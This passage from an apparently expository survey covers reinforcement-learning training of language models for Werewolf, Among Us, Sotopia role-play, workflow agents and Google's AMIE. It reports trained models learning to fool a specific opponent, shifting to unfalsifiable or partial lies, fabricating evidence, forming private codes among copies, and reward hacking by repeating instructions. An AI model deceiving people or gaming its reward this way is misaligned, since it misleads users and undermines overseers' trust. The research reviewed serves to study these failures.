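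The held-out games used the same opponent as training, Gemma, so He and colleagues also tested the model against Qwen3.8-27B, which it had never played. On the majority side (the villagers and their equivalents), GRPO raised its win rate from 41% to 57%, about as much as against Gemma. On the hidden side, the win rate stayed at 37.5%, whereas it had risen from 52% to 74% against Gemma. More than half of the total improvement against Gemma came from the hidden side, so much of what the model had learned was how to fool Gemma.

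The trained models with 1.7 billion and 4 billion parameters also matched GPT-4o's overall rating on 17 of the *SocialGym* games. Most of the improvement came from hidden-role games and one bargaining game. The models did not become significantly better at bluffing games such as Liar's Dice or at games about forming alliances, so transfer was limited even on this broader test.

### One seat, a whole team or every seat

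In the main experiment, the learning model occupied only one seat. Its teammates were frozen copies of the model taken after imitation training, and Gemma played the other side. In other runs, He and colleagues put the learning model in every seat on its team, or used self-play, with the learning model in every seat at the table.

When a whole team learned, the win rate on held-out games levelled off near 47%. At first, self-play improved as quickly as the other arrangements. It reached 42.8% on those games after 40 steps, while the ten shorter single-seat runs averaged 43.0% after 60. Near step 90, self-play training collapsed, and the model began writing until it hit the length limit. Restarting the training led to the same collapse. All the single-seat runs finished without collapsing.

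A game's rules can therefore supply the score without self-play supplying the other players. Go programs use both, but here the score worked better without full self-play. Some self-play remained, since the frozen teammates were earlier versions of the model, but they didn't change as the model learned.

Training with a teammate that is also changing is particularly risky in these games. The guarantee that makes a copy a safe opponent in Go applies to two players with opposed interests. Werewolf's two teams have opposed interests, but the members of each team win or lose together, so a team of copies can develop a private code, as the Hanabi programs did.

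*Training Language Models for Social Deduction with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Sarkar, Xia and colleagues, 2025) reports this happening in a text version of the video game *Among Us*. Four crewmates do tasks around a building while an imposter tries to kill them. When someone finds a body, the survivors talk and then vote. When all the crewmates learned together, they sometimes learned to send only blank lines during the discussion and vote out whoever spoke, which left the imposter as the only one talking. This won nearly every game against an imposter that didn't know the convention, but it would fail as soon as one crewmate spoke. Sarkar and colleagues prevented it by keeping one crewmate frozen, so that it didn't learn with the others.

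Self-play can also reward bad conversation, because one team wins even if both write nonsense. In *One Model, All Roles*, Jiang, Shi and colleagues (2026) had a 4-billion-parameter model play every seat in Werewolf, with a reward of 1 for the winning side and 0 for the losing side. Without intervention, the model repeated the game's instructions and mixed languages, and training failed. The researchers therefore first trained the model to imitate games between human experts, had GPT-5 remove the credit for poor turns, and stopped training when too many turns failed GPT-5's check. The trained model raised the werewolves' win rate from about 55% to 72%, but the method now depended on human examples and a judge model as well as the game's rules.

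Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2025) ran the best direct test of how the choice of opponents affects training, in *Multi-agent KTO*. They first trained a 14-billion-parameter model to imitate experts playing nine-player Werewolf. They then trained one version of it on games against itself and another on games with a mixture of models, using 20,000 examples for each. The table gives each version's win rate.

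| Model | Against the imitation model | Against GPT-4o | Average over six opponents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 50% | 56% | 49.9% |
| Then self-play | 62% | 44% | 48.3% |
| Then play with various models | 52% | 63% | 53.4% |

After self-play, the model beat its starting version more often but beat GPT-4o less often. The Facebook negotiators of 2017 had the same problem when they faced people. *Language Agents with Reinforcement Learning for Strategic Play in the Werewolf Game* (2023) gives a possible reason. Strategies in such games can form a cycle, as in rock-paper-scissors, so a model that keeps adapting to its latest copy may never become better overall. The paper's agent therefore trained with past versions of itself and with other agents that had fixed styles of play.

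Self-play isn't always worse. In SPIRAL's two-player games, it taught reasoning better than a fixed opponent did, and the collapse in He and colleagues' work might have been avoidable with other settings. Training against a single fixed opponent also has a drawback, as the hidden side's results show. For games with teams, the evidence favours varied partners and opponents, some of which don't learn.

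### Rewards for reading and influencing others

A win or loss is a vague signal of how well a player spoke, because a villager can identify both werewolves, explain why, and still lose when the others vote badly. In *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models*, Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2026) found that training on wins and losses alone did not reliably teach a model such games. As in the main experiment by He and colleagues, the model being trained played one seat and fixed models played the others. Its win rate in Werewolf reached 88% at one point but ended near 38%. In One Night Werewolf, a shorter version, it ended close to where it had started. In Avalon, a variant of Resistance, it rose from 23% to only 39%.

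The model improved steadily in one Avalon role, the Assassin. The Assassin belongs to the evil team and can still win after that team fails its missions by naming Merlin, a player who knows who is on the evil team. The result depends mainly on this one inference, so a win is a much more informative training signal. As the model improved, its messages shrank to brief agreement, because it had learned that it could win by reading the other players' conversation while contributing almost nothing.

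Zhang and colleagues then replaced the reward for winning with a sum of more specific scores:

R = a·reading + b·influence + c·events − penalties.

The weights a, b and c set how much each score counts. To score reading, the program asks players whom they suspect and compares their answers with the true roles. If a villager names players 2 and 5, and the werewolves are 2 and 6, half of the guesses are right and half of the werewolves are found, so the score is 0.5. Influence is higher when other players' later votes move the way the speaker intended, but a villager gets credit only if the votes move towards a werewolf. The events include voting out a werewolf, and the penalties cover invalid moves and illegal disclosure of hidden information. All of these scores can be computed from the game's records, so the reward still needs no judge model.

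This time the model played every seat on one side. Its win rate rose from about 25% to nearly 100% in six-player Werewolf, from 10% to at least 95% in the nine-player game, and from near zero to between 65% and 75% in Avalon. In nine-player Werewolf, the trained villagers also won between 72% and 96% of their games against each of nine other models. The werewolves varied across these tests, but the villagers' teammates were always copies of the trained model, so the villagers could have won by using a code that only the copies understood.

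Influencing the other players helps only if the speaker is right about their roles. Before any training, Zhang and colleagues asked Qwen3-4B to plan how it would sway the others, and its win rate as a villager fell from 21% to 12%. When they also asked it to write down its guesses about the hidden roles, the win rate rose to 34%.

Raters who didn't know which model they were reading also preferred the trained one. On a scale from 1 to 5, its games scored 2.52 overall, compared with 1.43 before training. They scored 2.00 for human-like play, up from 1.64, but this difference was not statistically significant in matched games. Zhang and colleagues describe the raters as invited people, but they also checked for bias from using Qwen3.7-Plus as both opponent and "scalable evaluator", so a model seems to have supplied some of the ratings.

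Sarkar and colleagues had earlier built a similar reward that scores every message. Before and after each one, the program asks all living crewmates whom they would vote for and reads off the probability that each gives to the real imposter. Training then does two things. It teaches the crewmates to give the real imposter a higher probability, which the researchers call listening, and it pays the speaker

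r = B_after − B_before,

where B is the sum of those probabilities. Suppose three crewmates give the imposter probabilities of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, and after a message they give 0.5, 0.4 and 0.6. The sum has risen from 0.9 to 1.5, so the speaker earns 0.6. A message that makes them doubt the right answer earns a negative reward.

The crewmates won about twice as often as crewmates trained only on the game's own rewards for winning and completing tasks. Most of the gain came from listening, while the speaking reward added relatively little. Against imposters that had trained repeatedly to beat them, the crewmates won between 51% and 56% of games. Like chatbots trained on human feedback, they needed a penalty for departing from the original language model. When the penalty was too weak, their discussions turned into random text within a few rounds.

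Ye and colleagues also found that scoring turns individually worked better than scoring them by the game's result. When they treated every turn from a won game as good and every turn from a lost game as bad, the model's average win rate fell from 49.6% to 45.8%. When they instead chose good and bad turns using rules of sensible play, the players' votes and a fact check by GPT-4o, it rose to 54.5%.

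They also tested their larger, 72-billion-parameter model against teams of experienced human players. It won 12 of 20 games, which is compatible with a true win rate of about 39% to 78%. Players asked to pick out the AI were right about this model 49% of the time, compared with 77% for GPT-4o. The model had a lot of help from 17 human experts, who provided 331 games and wrote down the reasons for their decisions.

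Wins and losses probably worked for He and colleagues because their model had learned to imitate winning play before GRPO began, and so made fewer of the basic mistakes that obscure the training signal. Each update also used 36 different deals, but this seems less important, since all ten runs with half as many deals still improved at the games used in training. The more specific rewards can teach weaker models, but the program needs access to a hidden fact to calculate them. Such a fact is seldom available for a conversation about a faulty appliance or a difficult colleague.

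### What the players learned to say

He and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 5.5 to label what the model did in its speeches and counted the votes directly. The table gives percentages across the test games.

| Behaviour | Untrained | After imitation | 180 steps | 240 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Votes for a hidden player (held-out games) | 38 | 47 | 64 | 65 |
| Speeches by the majority side that call for a vote | 2 | 8 | 32 | 14 |
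| Speeches by the hidden side that accuse a known innocent | 17 | 22 | 34 | 40 |
| Speeches by the hidden side that state a known falsehood | 20 | 13 | 8 | 7 |
| Speeches that nearly copy an earlier one | 19 | 19 | 43 | 24 |

The village side learned to share information and vote together. Seers reported what they had found out in 63% of their speeches, up from 35% after imitation training. The villagers all voted for the same werewolf on the first day in 37 of 60 games, up from 15 before GRPO, and won 36 of the 37.

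Some of this coordination was crude. In one game, the Seer said it seemed suspicious that two players were pushing to target a villager named Shirley. The other three villagers repeated this word for word, including Shirley, who referred to herself by name. They then voted out a werewolf and won. Repeating the Seer is a good way to line up votes, and the model was not rewarded for sounding natural. A judge model's rating of the speeches' believability fell from 6.5 to 5.5 out of 10 when copying peaked, and recovered by step 240.

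Training shifted the hidden side towards lies that nobody could disprove, because the reward penalises lies only when they lose the game. Other players can check a false claim about a vote or a clue, and a liar who gets caught tends to lose. They can't refute an accusation such as "Robert's consistent push for himself is very suspicious", which one spy made against a loyal player.

The same shift appeared outside the games. *AI-LieDar* (Su, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) sets up conversations in which an assistant's instructions conflict with honesty, such as having to sell a product with a defect that the customer doesn't know about. A judge model classifies the assistant as truthful, partially lying (leaving out important facts or being evasive), or stating something false. Using a simulated user, He and colleagues ran 290 of these conversations.

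| Stage | Truthful | Partial lies | Outright falsehoods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 16% | 22% | 62% |
| After imitating won games | 26% | 27% | 47% |
| After 180 steps of GRPO | 21% | 39% | 40% |
| After 240 steps of GRPO | 24% | 45% | 31% |

Imitation made the model somewhat more honest. When a customer asked about a bag, the untrained model wrote that there were no known issues, while the imitation-trained model mentioned a problem with the zipper. GRPO then reduced outright falsehoods further, but partial lies increased, and the share of truthful conversations did not change significantly. A test that counted only outright falsehoods would have wrongly shown a large improvement in honesty.

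Rewarding players for leading others to the truth doesn't stop them from making things up. In Sarkar and colleagues' work, crewmates earned points only when the others became more certain of the real imposter, and an invented sighting that exposed the imposter earned as much as a real one. The crewmates sometimes made up evidence to convince the others.

Models also deceive in games without being trained on them. In *Four Bridges* (2026), frontier models playing a new game behaved deceptively 73% of the time on average, with rates from 6% to 100%, although nobody had told them to deceive. In the same experiments, adjusting a model's internal activity in a direction associated with honesty reduced deception, and stronger adjustments reduced it further. A method like this could help limit deception during game training, since the rules reward honest and dishonest wins equally.

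## Social role-play scored by a judge model

The rules of Werewolf determine who won, but most social conversations have goals and no rules for deciding whether they were met. When someone tries to make up with a friend after an argument or settle a dispute with a neighbour, no program can compute how well it went. Researchers who train models on such conversations often use Sotopia (2023), a collection of role-plays in which two characters with private goals talk and a judge model scores the whole conversation.

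### Seven scores for one conversation

Sotopia has 90 scenarios and 40 characters, each with a background, a personality and a secret. Each player knows the situation and their own character's goal, but not the other character's. Players can speak, gesture or act. At the end, the judge scores each character on seven scales.

*Sotopia-RL* (Yu, Qi and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which Donovan wants to persuade his friend Noah to watch a comedy. Donovan's secret is that he has released classified government information online. He gives Noah some reasons and offers to buy him a bubble tea, and Noah agrees.

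| Scale | Range | Donovan's score | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | 0 to 10 | 9 | Noah agrees to the comedy |
| Believability | 0 to 10 | 9 | Donovan adapts his argument naturally |
| Relationship | −5 to 5 | 3 | They settle the matter respectfully |
| Knowledge | 0 to 10 | 2 | Donovan learns almost nothing new |
| Secret | −10 to 0 | 0 | He gives nothing away |
| Social rules | −10 to 0 | 0 | He breaks none |
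| Money and goods | −5 to 5 | −1 | He has to pay for the tea |

The overall score is the average of the seven scores, about 3.1 here out of a maximum of 5.7. Anyone can check whether Noah agreed to the comedy, but it takes judgement to decide that the friendship improved by 3 points rather than 1.

### Dividing the score among the turns

In the first training method, Sotopia-π (2024), a model imitated conversations that a stronger GPT model had held with itself, then talked to itself and trained on the conversations that a judge rated highly. Training on whole conversations also teaches the model to imitate their poor turns. When Yu and colleagues repeated the method with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the self-play stage barely changed the goal score on Sotopia's 14 hardest scenarios (6.76 before, 6.84 after) and lowered it across all 90, from 7.80 to 7.36.

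Yu and colleagues therefore scored each turn separately:

1. GPT-4o plays both characters in 100 scenarios, and the small model learns to imitate these conversations.
2. GPT-4o reads a finished conversation and gives one character a goal score G, such as 9.
3. It then rates how much each of that character's turns mattered to the goal, from 0 for no effect to 3 for a large one. The program converts this to a share a between 0 and 1.
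4. The turn's score is G · a.
5. The program does the same for relationship and knowledge, puts the three scores on a common scale and averages them.
6. A second small model, the reward model, learns to predict this average from the conversation up to that turn.
7. The policy writes 16 versions of a turn, the reward model scores them, and GRPO makes the better ones more likely.

GPT-4o rates each turn knowing how the conversation ended, while the reward model has to rate it without seeing what follows. When GPT-4o rated turns with this hindsight, the trained model's goal score was 7.81. Without it, the score was 6.69, no better than after imitation.

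Yu and colleagues also compared ways of dividing a conversation's score among its turns, using only the goal score. The table shows each method applied to a conversation with a goal score of 9 and three turns rated 3, 1 and 0, along with the trained model's result on the hard scenarios.

| How the score is divided | First turn | Second turn | Third turn | Goal score after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
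| Every turn gets the full score | 9 | 9 | 9 | 5.61 |
| The most important turn gets everything | 9 | 0 | 0 | 6.64 |
| The turns share a total of 9 | 6.75 | 2.25 | 0 | 6.74 |
| Each turn gets credit for its own importance | 9 | 3 | 0 | 7.21 |

Giving every turn the full score, the usual practice in reinforcement learning on language models, left the model well below the 6.76 it had reached by imitation. The drawback of dividing a fixed total among the turns is that a useful turn gets less credit when other turns in the conversation are useful too.

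Adding relationship and knowledge to the reward raised the goal score from 7.21 to 7.81. A model rewarded only for relationship scored 7.24 on the goal scale, slightly higher than the model rewarded only for the goal. Being friendly may help characters get what they want, but the judge may also give friendly conversations higher scores on every scale.

### One model in every role

In Sotopia-RL, the model improves single turns in conversations that have already been sampled. Jiang and colleagues instead trained on complete conversations and had the learning model play everyone in them. Their method is called OMAR, after the paper's title, and they used it for both Werewolf and Sotopia. In Sotopia, it works as follows:

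1. The program gives each copy of the model the conversation so far and the description of one character.
2. All the copies write their next message at the same moment, and the program adds these messages to the shared conversation.
3. This continues until a character reaches their goal or leaves, or until each has had five turns.
4. GPT-5 scores every character on the seven scales, and the combined score becomes that character's reward.
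5. The model learns from all the characters' messages, so it practises being both the seller and the buyer.

Jiang and colleagues started from about 3,200 Sotopia conversations, keeping the characters and at most the first two rounds of each. They trained the model, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen, by imitation before starting self-play.

GRPO doesn't suit this arrangement, because it compares several attempts at the same task. A buyer and a seller have different tasks, and each one's result depends on the other. OMAR therefore uses PPO, with a value function that estimates the final score as the conversation goes along. Ordinary PPO would treat the conversation as one very long string of words, which makes the credit for each word noisy, so OMAR first works out the credit for each turn. In simplified form,

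credit for turn t = d_t + 0.9 · d_(t+1) + 0.9² · d_(t+2) + …, with d_t = V_(t+1) − V_t.

V_t is the estimate at turn t, and after the last turn the judge's score replaces the next estimate. Suppose the estimates at three turns are 2.0, 1.5 and 2.5, and the judge then gives 3.0. The differences are −0.5, 1.0 and 0.5, so the turns get credits of about 0.8, 1.45 and 0.5. The second turn gets the most credit because the estimate rose most after it. The program then treats each turn's credit as a reward at its last word and repeats the calculation for the words within the turn. Unlike Sotopia-RL, this method doesn't need a model to rate how much each turn mattered.

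Self-play scores can't measure progress here because one copy's gain is largely the other's loss, however good both become. For example, a seller may want $2.00 a pound for apples when the buyer wants to pay $1.50. Jiang and colleagues therefore tested the trained model in 100 conversations with the untrained one. It did moderately but consistently better on the scales that training had rewarded, and better than a model trained with Sotopia-RL against the same opponent. The improvement was larger on five scales not used in training: seeking compromise, persuasion, making commitments, empathy and seeking mutual benefit. In the apple negotiation, the trained model offered $1.80 with delivery if the buyer ordered in bulk.

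Jiang and colleagues see this as social skill that emerged without supervision. They attribute the compromises to the judge's scoring, which gives partial credit for partly reaching a goal, so a character who compromises scores higher than one who holds out. Some of the commitments also never have to be kept, because the simulation ends before they come due. For example, one character wanted fried chicken and the other wanted to eat healthily, so the model proposed fried chicken that night and promised a salad bar the next day.

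GPT-5 supplied the training reward, a version of GPT-5 also judged the test, and no people rated the conversations, so the evaluation doesn't show how much of the improvement was real. The evidence from Werewolf is also limited. Werewolves who survived to the end concealed their identity in 59% of cases, compared with 35% for those eliminated earlier. This links concealment to survival but doesn't show that training taught the model to conceal.

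Jiang and colleagues saw reward hacking. With one score at the end, a bad turn earns credit whenever the conversation turns out well, and small models soon began repeating their instructions or mixing languages. GPT-5 therefore also checked whether each message was natural, showed some reasoning, had the right format and avoided these faults. A turn that failed lost its reward. Even so, they had to stop training when too many turns failed or the model's choice of words became increasingly random. Because everyone speaks at once, the model also never practises waiting for its turn or deciding to stay quiet.

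### Characters who know each other's secrets

OMAR uses one model for every character, but each copy sees only its own character's goal and secret. In many other simulated conversations, a single model sees every character's goal and secret and writes both sides. Zhou, Su and colleagues (2024), in *Is this the real life?*, tested how much difference this makes by running Sotopia scenarios in three setups: one model writing the whole conversation, separate agents that saw only their own goals and secrets, and separate agents that also saw each other's. GPT-3.5 and the open model Mixtral each produced 450 conversations per setup, and GPT-4 scored them.

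Characters in scripts reached their goals significantly more often than separate agents who knew only their own side, because the scriptwriter knew both sides. In one scenario, two strangers at a party have to find a friend they share. The scriptwriter can see both of their friend lists, while separate agents have to ask each other. Agents who could see each other's information did about as well as the scriptwriter.

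In bargaining, seeing the other side's information did not guarantee a deal. Scripted buyers and sellers always made one, while separate agents tended to leave when a deal looked unlikely. A scriptwriter knows both characters' limits and also controls their decisions, so it can write that they agree.

People also found the scripts more natural, partly because the separate agents wrote overly long messages. Because the scripts seemed like good training material, Zhou and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 on 1,252 of them. The model improved only slightly when it had to play one character without knowing the other's mind. Characters in the scripts reach agreements without having to find out what the other wants, so the scripts don't teach much of the skill a real conversation requires.

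### A checklist for each turn

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SocialRL*, returned to scoring individual turns, this time while the conversation is still going on. A reward model reads each message and writes two to four pass-or-fail criteria for it on each of six dimensions: progress towards the goal, tactics, sensitivity to the other person, staying in character, coherence, and the quality of the message itself. If three of four criteria pass, that dimension scores 0.75. The reward for a turn is

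reward = 0.3 · (w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + w₆r₆),

where the r's are the six scores and the w's are weights that add up to 1. The last turn also earns a reward for the outcome. The reward model changes the weights as the conversation develops, stressing rapport at the start, the goal in the middle, and a balance between the goal and the relationship at the end.

As in OMAR, PPO with a value function passes later rewards back to earlier turns, but here the policy talks to a separate model rather than copies of itself. Wang and colleagues tested each part of the design with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model talking to GPT-5.5. The untrained model reached its goal in 52.5% of conversations. Training with only the outcome reward raised this to 53.2%, and the full design raised it to 63.3%. Replacing PPO with GRPO while keeping all the rewards gave 53.4%. They attribute the lower result to GRPO comparing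 each turn with an average over the whole group, even though one conversation may be close to agreement and another close to a quarrel at the same point. A value function can take that difference into account.

This model therefore learned almost nothing from the final score alone, which agrees with what Yu and colleagues found when they gave every turn the full score. OMAR did report gains from a final score, but its conversations were shorter, and its judge gave partial marks, which carry more information than the 1 or 0 given by Wang and colleagues' judge.

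A turn that passes every item on the checklist earns 0.3, so ten such turns earn 3 before any discount for delay. If success is worth 1, the model can earn more by writing turns that the reward model scores highly than by reaching its goal, and longer conversations allow more such turns.

Across four models and four sets of scenarios, training raised goal achievement by an average of 9.2 percentage points, but some scores fell. On Sotopia's hard scenarios with GPT-5.5 as the partner, one Qwen model's goal score fell from 6.58 to 5.94, and Google's small Gemma model fell from 7.05 to 6.22. Wang and colleagues also found that their models compromised too much and became rigid when the other side did something unexpected.

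One of their examples raises doubts about the label. Ethan wants Benjamin to take his turns faster in a board game. The untrained model, playing Ethan, goes along politely until Benjamin proposes a one-minute limit, and the judge gives Ethan 0 because the idea was not his. The trained model proposes a timer, accepts Benjamin's suggestion of ninety seconds and gets 1. The first conversation scored lower even though it produced the shorter limit.

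### Do people agree with the judge?

He and colleagues trained on hidden-role games partly because they consider judge models expensive, inconsistent and open to reward hacking. Yu and colleagues test this concern most directly by having people score the same kind of conversations that GPT-4o scored. The table gives the average goal scores on the hard scenarios. The last column gives the correlation between people's scores and the judge's for individual conversations, where 1 is a perfect correlation.

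| Training | GPT-4o | People | Difference | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sotopia-π | 6.84 | 5.41 | 1.43 | 0.67 |
| Turn scores, goal only | 7.21 | 5.80 | 1.41 | 0.75 |
| Turn scores, three dimensions | 7.81 | 5.89 | 1.92 | 0.87 |

Adding relationship and knowledge to the reward raised the judge's score by 0.60 but people's by only 0.09. The gap between the judge's scores and people's was therefore largest for the model trained most heavily on the judge's preferences. But people read only 28 conversations for each method. If scores for single conversations vary by about 2 points, chance could shift the difference between two such averages by a point either way. The human ratings are therefore too few to show whether adding relationship and knowledge helped.

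Yu and colleagues use several checks to argue that their model did not hack its reward. When they replaced GPT-4o with four other judges, the fully trained model still beat the one trained only by imitation, by 0.86 to 1.49 points. It also did better with all five conversation partners they tried, although the gain was only 0.17 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Four people rated the importance of turns in 20 conversations, and their ratings correlated with GPT-4o's at 0.64 to 0.77, not far below their agreement with each other. A separate safety test showed no increase in toxic writing.

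The results with different partners are good evidence that the model had not merely learned a private code with one of them. The results with different judges are less reassuring, because adding the two dimensions raised the scores from all five by 0.56 to 0.90 points but barely changed the ratings from people. Using several judge models guards against one model's quirks, but the models can still share a preference.

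A judge model can exaggerate how much training has improved conversations even when its scores correlate highly with human ratings. Wang and colleagues had three people check 100 conversations and found that their ratings correlated with the judge's at 0.93 for goals and 0.95 for relationships, so the judge can tell good conversations from bad ones. But in Yu and colleagues' results, the correlation was highest for the model whose scores the judge inflated most.

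Training also had a side effect on secret-keeping, which the reward left out. Across all of Sotopia's scenarios, the average secret-keeping score fell from −0.09 after imitation to −0.61 with the three-part reward, and to −1.31 when the goal counted double. The model's messages grew from 37 words to 77 on average, and its conversations from 14 turns to almost 20. Yu and colleagues present the extra length as a sign of engagement, but long messages were among the faults that made Zhou and colleagues' separate agents seem unnatural.

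Copying speeches led to a similar trade-off for He and colleagues' game-trained models. On Sotopia's scales, their goal scores rose by 0.4 to 0.8 points while believability fell by 0.8 to 1.6. A reward that counted only goals would have encouraged the copying. Adding believability to the reward isn't an easy fix, because when Yu and colleagues did so, the goal score on the hard scenarios dropped from 7.81 to 6.30.

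In the human checks in these studies, people only read the dialogues. Nobody had to negotiate or share resources with the trained model, or decide whether to trust its promises. Yu and colleagues leave conversations with real people to future work.

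## Practice consultations with simulated patients and customers

A program can check whether some conversations achieved their purpose. A customer-service agent should ask certain questions in a certain order, and a doctor should find out what is wrong with the patient. If developers write the procedure or the illness into a simulation beforehand, they can score the conversation against it, which is more reliable than asking a judge model to rate a chat between friends. But a model still has to play the customer or the patient, and it may behave very differently from the people the assistant will later serve.

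### Following a workflow

*Bootstrapping LLM-based Task-Oriented Dialogue Agents via Self-Talk* (Ulmer, Mansimov and colleagues, 2024) used workflows, which are lists of questions that branch according to the answers. A model with 7 billion parameters played the agent, such as a shopkeeper, a doctor or a genie, and a 30-billion-parameter model from the same family played the client. Only the agent learned, so this is self-play in a loose sense.

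The agent kept losing its place in the workflow, so the researchers had a language model match each client message to the closest prepared answer. The program then gave the agent the next question on that branch. If no prepared answer was close, the agent had to improvise.

To measure how much of the workflow a conversation completed, a program compared the agent's words with the prepared questions. It used ROUGE-L, a score based on the longest series of words that two sentences share in the same order. If the prepared question is "What potion are you looking for?" and the agent asks "What kind of potion are you looking for today?", all six prepared words appear in order and the score is 0.80 out of 1. If the agent instead asks "Which brew would you like?", only "you" matches and the score is 0.18, although the question means the same thing. A step counted as complete when the score passed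 a threshold. In 50 conversations that the researchers also checked by hand, the program's count of completed steps correlated with theirs at 0.67.

Ulmer and colleagues generated about 9,000 conversations, fine-tuned the agent once on a filtered subset of them, and tested it in 100 new ones.

| Conversations used for training | Average steps completed | Conversations that reached an ending |
|---|---|---|
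| None | 2.15 | 26% |
| All | 2.22 | 29% |
| A random 10% | 2.15 | 24% |
| The 5% that completed most of the workflow | 2.54 | 36% |
| The 1% that completed most of the workflow | 2.31 | 29% |

Selection helped until it left too few conversations to learn from. The gain is modest, and with 100 test conversations a rise from 26% to 36% could be chance. Nine people judged 20 conversations per model and rated the agent trained on the best 5% higher on nearly every question. But they rated another agent, trained on conversations with at least five completed steps, no better than the baselines on several questions, although it had also done well on the automatic count.

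Some trained agents ignored the workflow after the first question or went back to the beginning and got stuck in a loop. When a client gave an answer that the workflow didn't cover, the agent usually improvised and never recovered. Repeating the whole cycle brought small gains at first, then became unstable when too few conversations passed the filter. An agent can also earn the label by asking every question on the list without giving the client anything useful.

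### How AMIE practises medicine

It is better to check a diagnosis than the wording of a question. Google used this approach to train AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer), a system for medical consultations by text, which Tu, Schaekermann and colleagues (2025) describe in *Towards conversational diagnostic artificial intelligence*.

AMIE's developers began with human material. They fine-tuned Google's language model PaLM 2 on medical exam questions, answers and summaries written by experts, and 89,027 transcripts of real consultations in the United States. The transcripts were full of interruptions and slang and covered only 168 conditions and reasons for a visit. Simulated consultations covered 5,230 conditions.

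AMIE played every part in these simulations. The developers call the steps that produce and improve one consultation the inner loop:

1. A program picks a disease and searches the web for its typical patients, symptoms and treatment. AMIE turns the results into a patient's story, which includes the diagnosis.
2. One copy of AMIE plays the patient, who knows the story, and another plays the doctor, who doesn't. A third copy decides when the consultation is over.
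3. A fourth copy, the critic, knows the diagnosis and comments on the doctor's performance.
4. The doctor sees the same patient again from the beginning, with the critic's comments and the earlier transcript to hand. The program repeats the criticism and the new attempt once more.

*Towards Conversational Diagnostic AI* (Tu, Palepu and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the paper, gives the instructions. The patient must answer honestly, and the doctor may ask no more than two questions at a time. The critic checks that the doctor is empathetic and concise, doesn't repeat questions, sounds natural and gets the facts right. It also checks that the doctor asks enough to identify at least two likely diagnoses and then narrows them down to the right one.

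The outer loop trains the model on the results. Each round produces 11,686 consultations, four for each of 613 common conditions and two for each of 4,617 rarer ones. A program discards those in which the doctor failed to reach an accurate diagnosis. AMIE then trains on the remaining consultations, learning to write both the doctor's and the patient's messages, and on the original human material. The new version plays all the parts in the next round.

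Tu and colleagues could check the diagnosis automatically because they had chosen the disease. The label therefore depends on a fact hidden from one of the speakers, much like the werewolves' identities in Werewolf. But by the last attempt the doctor has read comments from a critic who knows the answer, so a correct diagnosis doesn't prove that the doctor's questions uncovered it. Empathy and clarity can't be checked against a hidden fact, so the method relies on the critic's judgement for those. Unlike a self-play opponent in Go, the patients also don't become more difficult as the doctor improves.

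### The comparison with doctors

Medical schools often test students with actors who play patients. Tu and colleagues used this kind of exam to compare AMIE with 20 primary-care doctors in 159 scenarios from Canada, India and the UK. In each scenario, an actor had two text consultations of up to 20 minutes each, one with AMIE and one with a doctor, in random order and without knowing which was which. AMIE and the doctor then each listed three to ten possible diagnoses in order of likelihood. Three specialists rated each case.

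AMIE's list contained the correct diagnosis significantly more often than the doctors' lists, whether the researchers counted only the first entry or as many as ten. The doctors listed 5.4 diagnoses on average, which put them at a disadvantage when the researchers counted more entries, but not when they counted only the first. The specialists rated AMIE significantly higher than the doctors on 30 of 32 scales, and the actors did so on 25 of 26. The specialists' ratings for made-up information did not differ significantly.

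These results show that the finished system did well, but not how much self-play contributed. AMIE also had PaLM 2's general knowledge and the human training material, and it reasoned in three steps before every reply. To isolate the effect of self-play, the actors would have had to consult a version of AMIE trained without it. The most direct evidence is that simulated consultations scored higher on four measures of conversation after the critic's comments than before. AMIE gave those scores, though its ratings agreed with the specialists' about as well as the specialists agreed with each other.

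Another test suggests that AMIE was about as good as the doctors at getting information and that its advantage came from interpreting it better. When Tu and colleagues gave AMIE the transcripts of the doctors' consultations, it diagnosed the patients about as accurately as it did from its own. Practice consultations ought to help most with questioning, while skill at interpretation could have come largely from the base model and the exam questions.

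The setting also favoured AMIE. The doctors were not used to consulting by text chat, and AMIE wrote much longer replies, which may have seemed more caring. Only 13 of the 159 scenarios involved no new disease, whereas much of a primary-care doctor's work is ruling disease out.

### From actors to patients

Real patients have since used AMIE. From April to November 2025, 100 people chatted with it up to five days before an urgent-care appointment at a Boston clinic, while a doctor watched each conversation live. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) reports that the supervising doctors never had to stop a conversation for safety reasons, though they stepped in three times to clarify or correct something.

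Eight weeks later, doctors used the medical records to establish the final diagnosis for the 98 patients who had kept their appointments. AMIE had listed that diagnosis in 88 cases and put it first in 55. Evaluators who didn't know the source found no significant difference between AMIE and the clinic's staff in the quality of their diagnoses or the safety of their treatment plans. They rated the staff's plans as more practical and better value for money. The staff could examine the patients and had usually read AMIE's conversation first, so the comparison is uneven.

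This study provides no evidence about self-play, because the AMIE used in the clinic was a different system. It ran on Google's general-purpose Gemini 2.5 models, with detailed instructions but no medical fine-tuning. The developers used simulated patients only to refine those instructions. A newer general model could therefore hold useful consultations without the original AMIE's training, although nobody has compared the two systems directly in the clinic.

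Later research covers treatment over several visits. In *Towards conversational artificial intelligence for disease management* (2026), actors completed a series of three text consultations, about two days apart, once with AMIE and once with a doctor. Google reports that AMIE matched 21 primary-care doctors in its overall reasoning about treatment, and that its plans were more precise and closer to clinical guidelines. Google Research also announced a trial with the US healthcare provider Included Health in *Collaborating on a nationwide randomized study of AI in real-world virtual care*. Such a trial can show whether patients benefit, but it would need a separate group using a self-trained model to show whether practice consultations help.

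### Scoring a reply by what follows

Most requests to a chatbot have no hidden diagnosis to find, and users often don't know exactly what they want. A good assistant would ask them, but training on ratings of single replies discourages this, because a question doesn't solve the user's problem by itself. *CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) therefore scored each reply by simulating the conversation that might follow it.

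The method starts from a task with a known solution, such as a programming problem with tests. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini plays a user who wants that solution. For each possible reply, the program simulates several continuations, usually limited to a few turns, and averages their scores:

reward = average of [S − min(λ·T, 1) + J].

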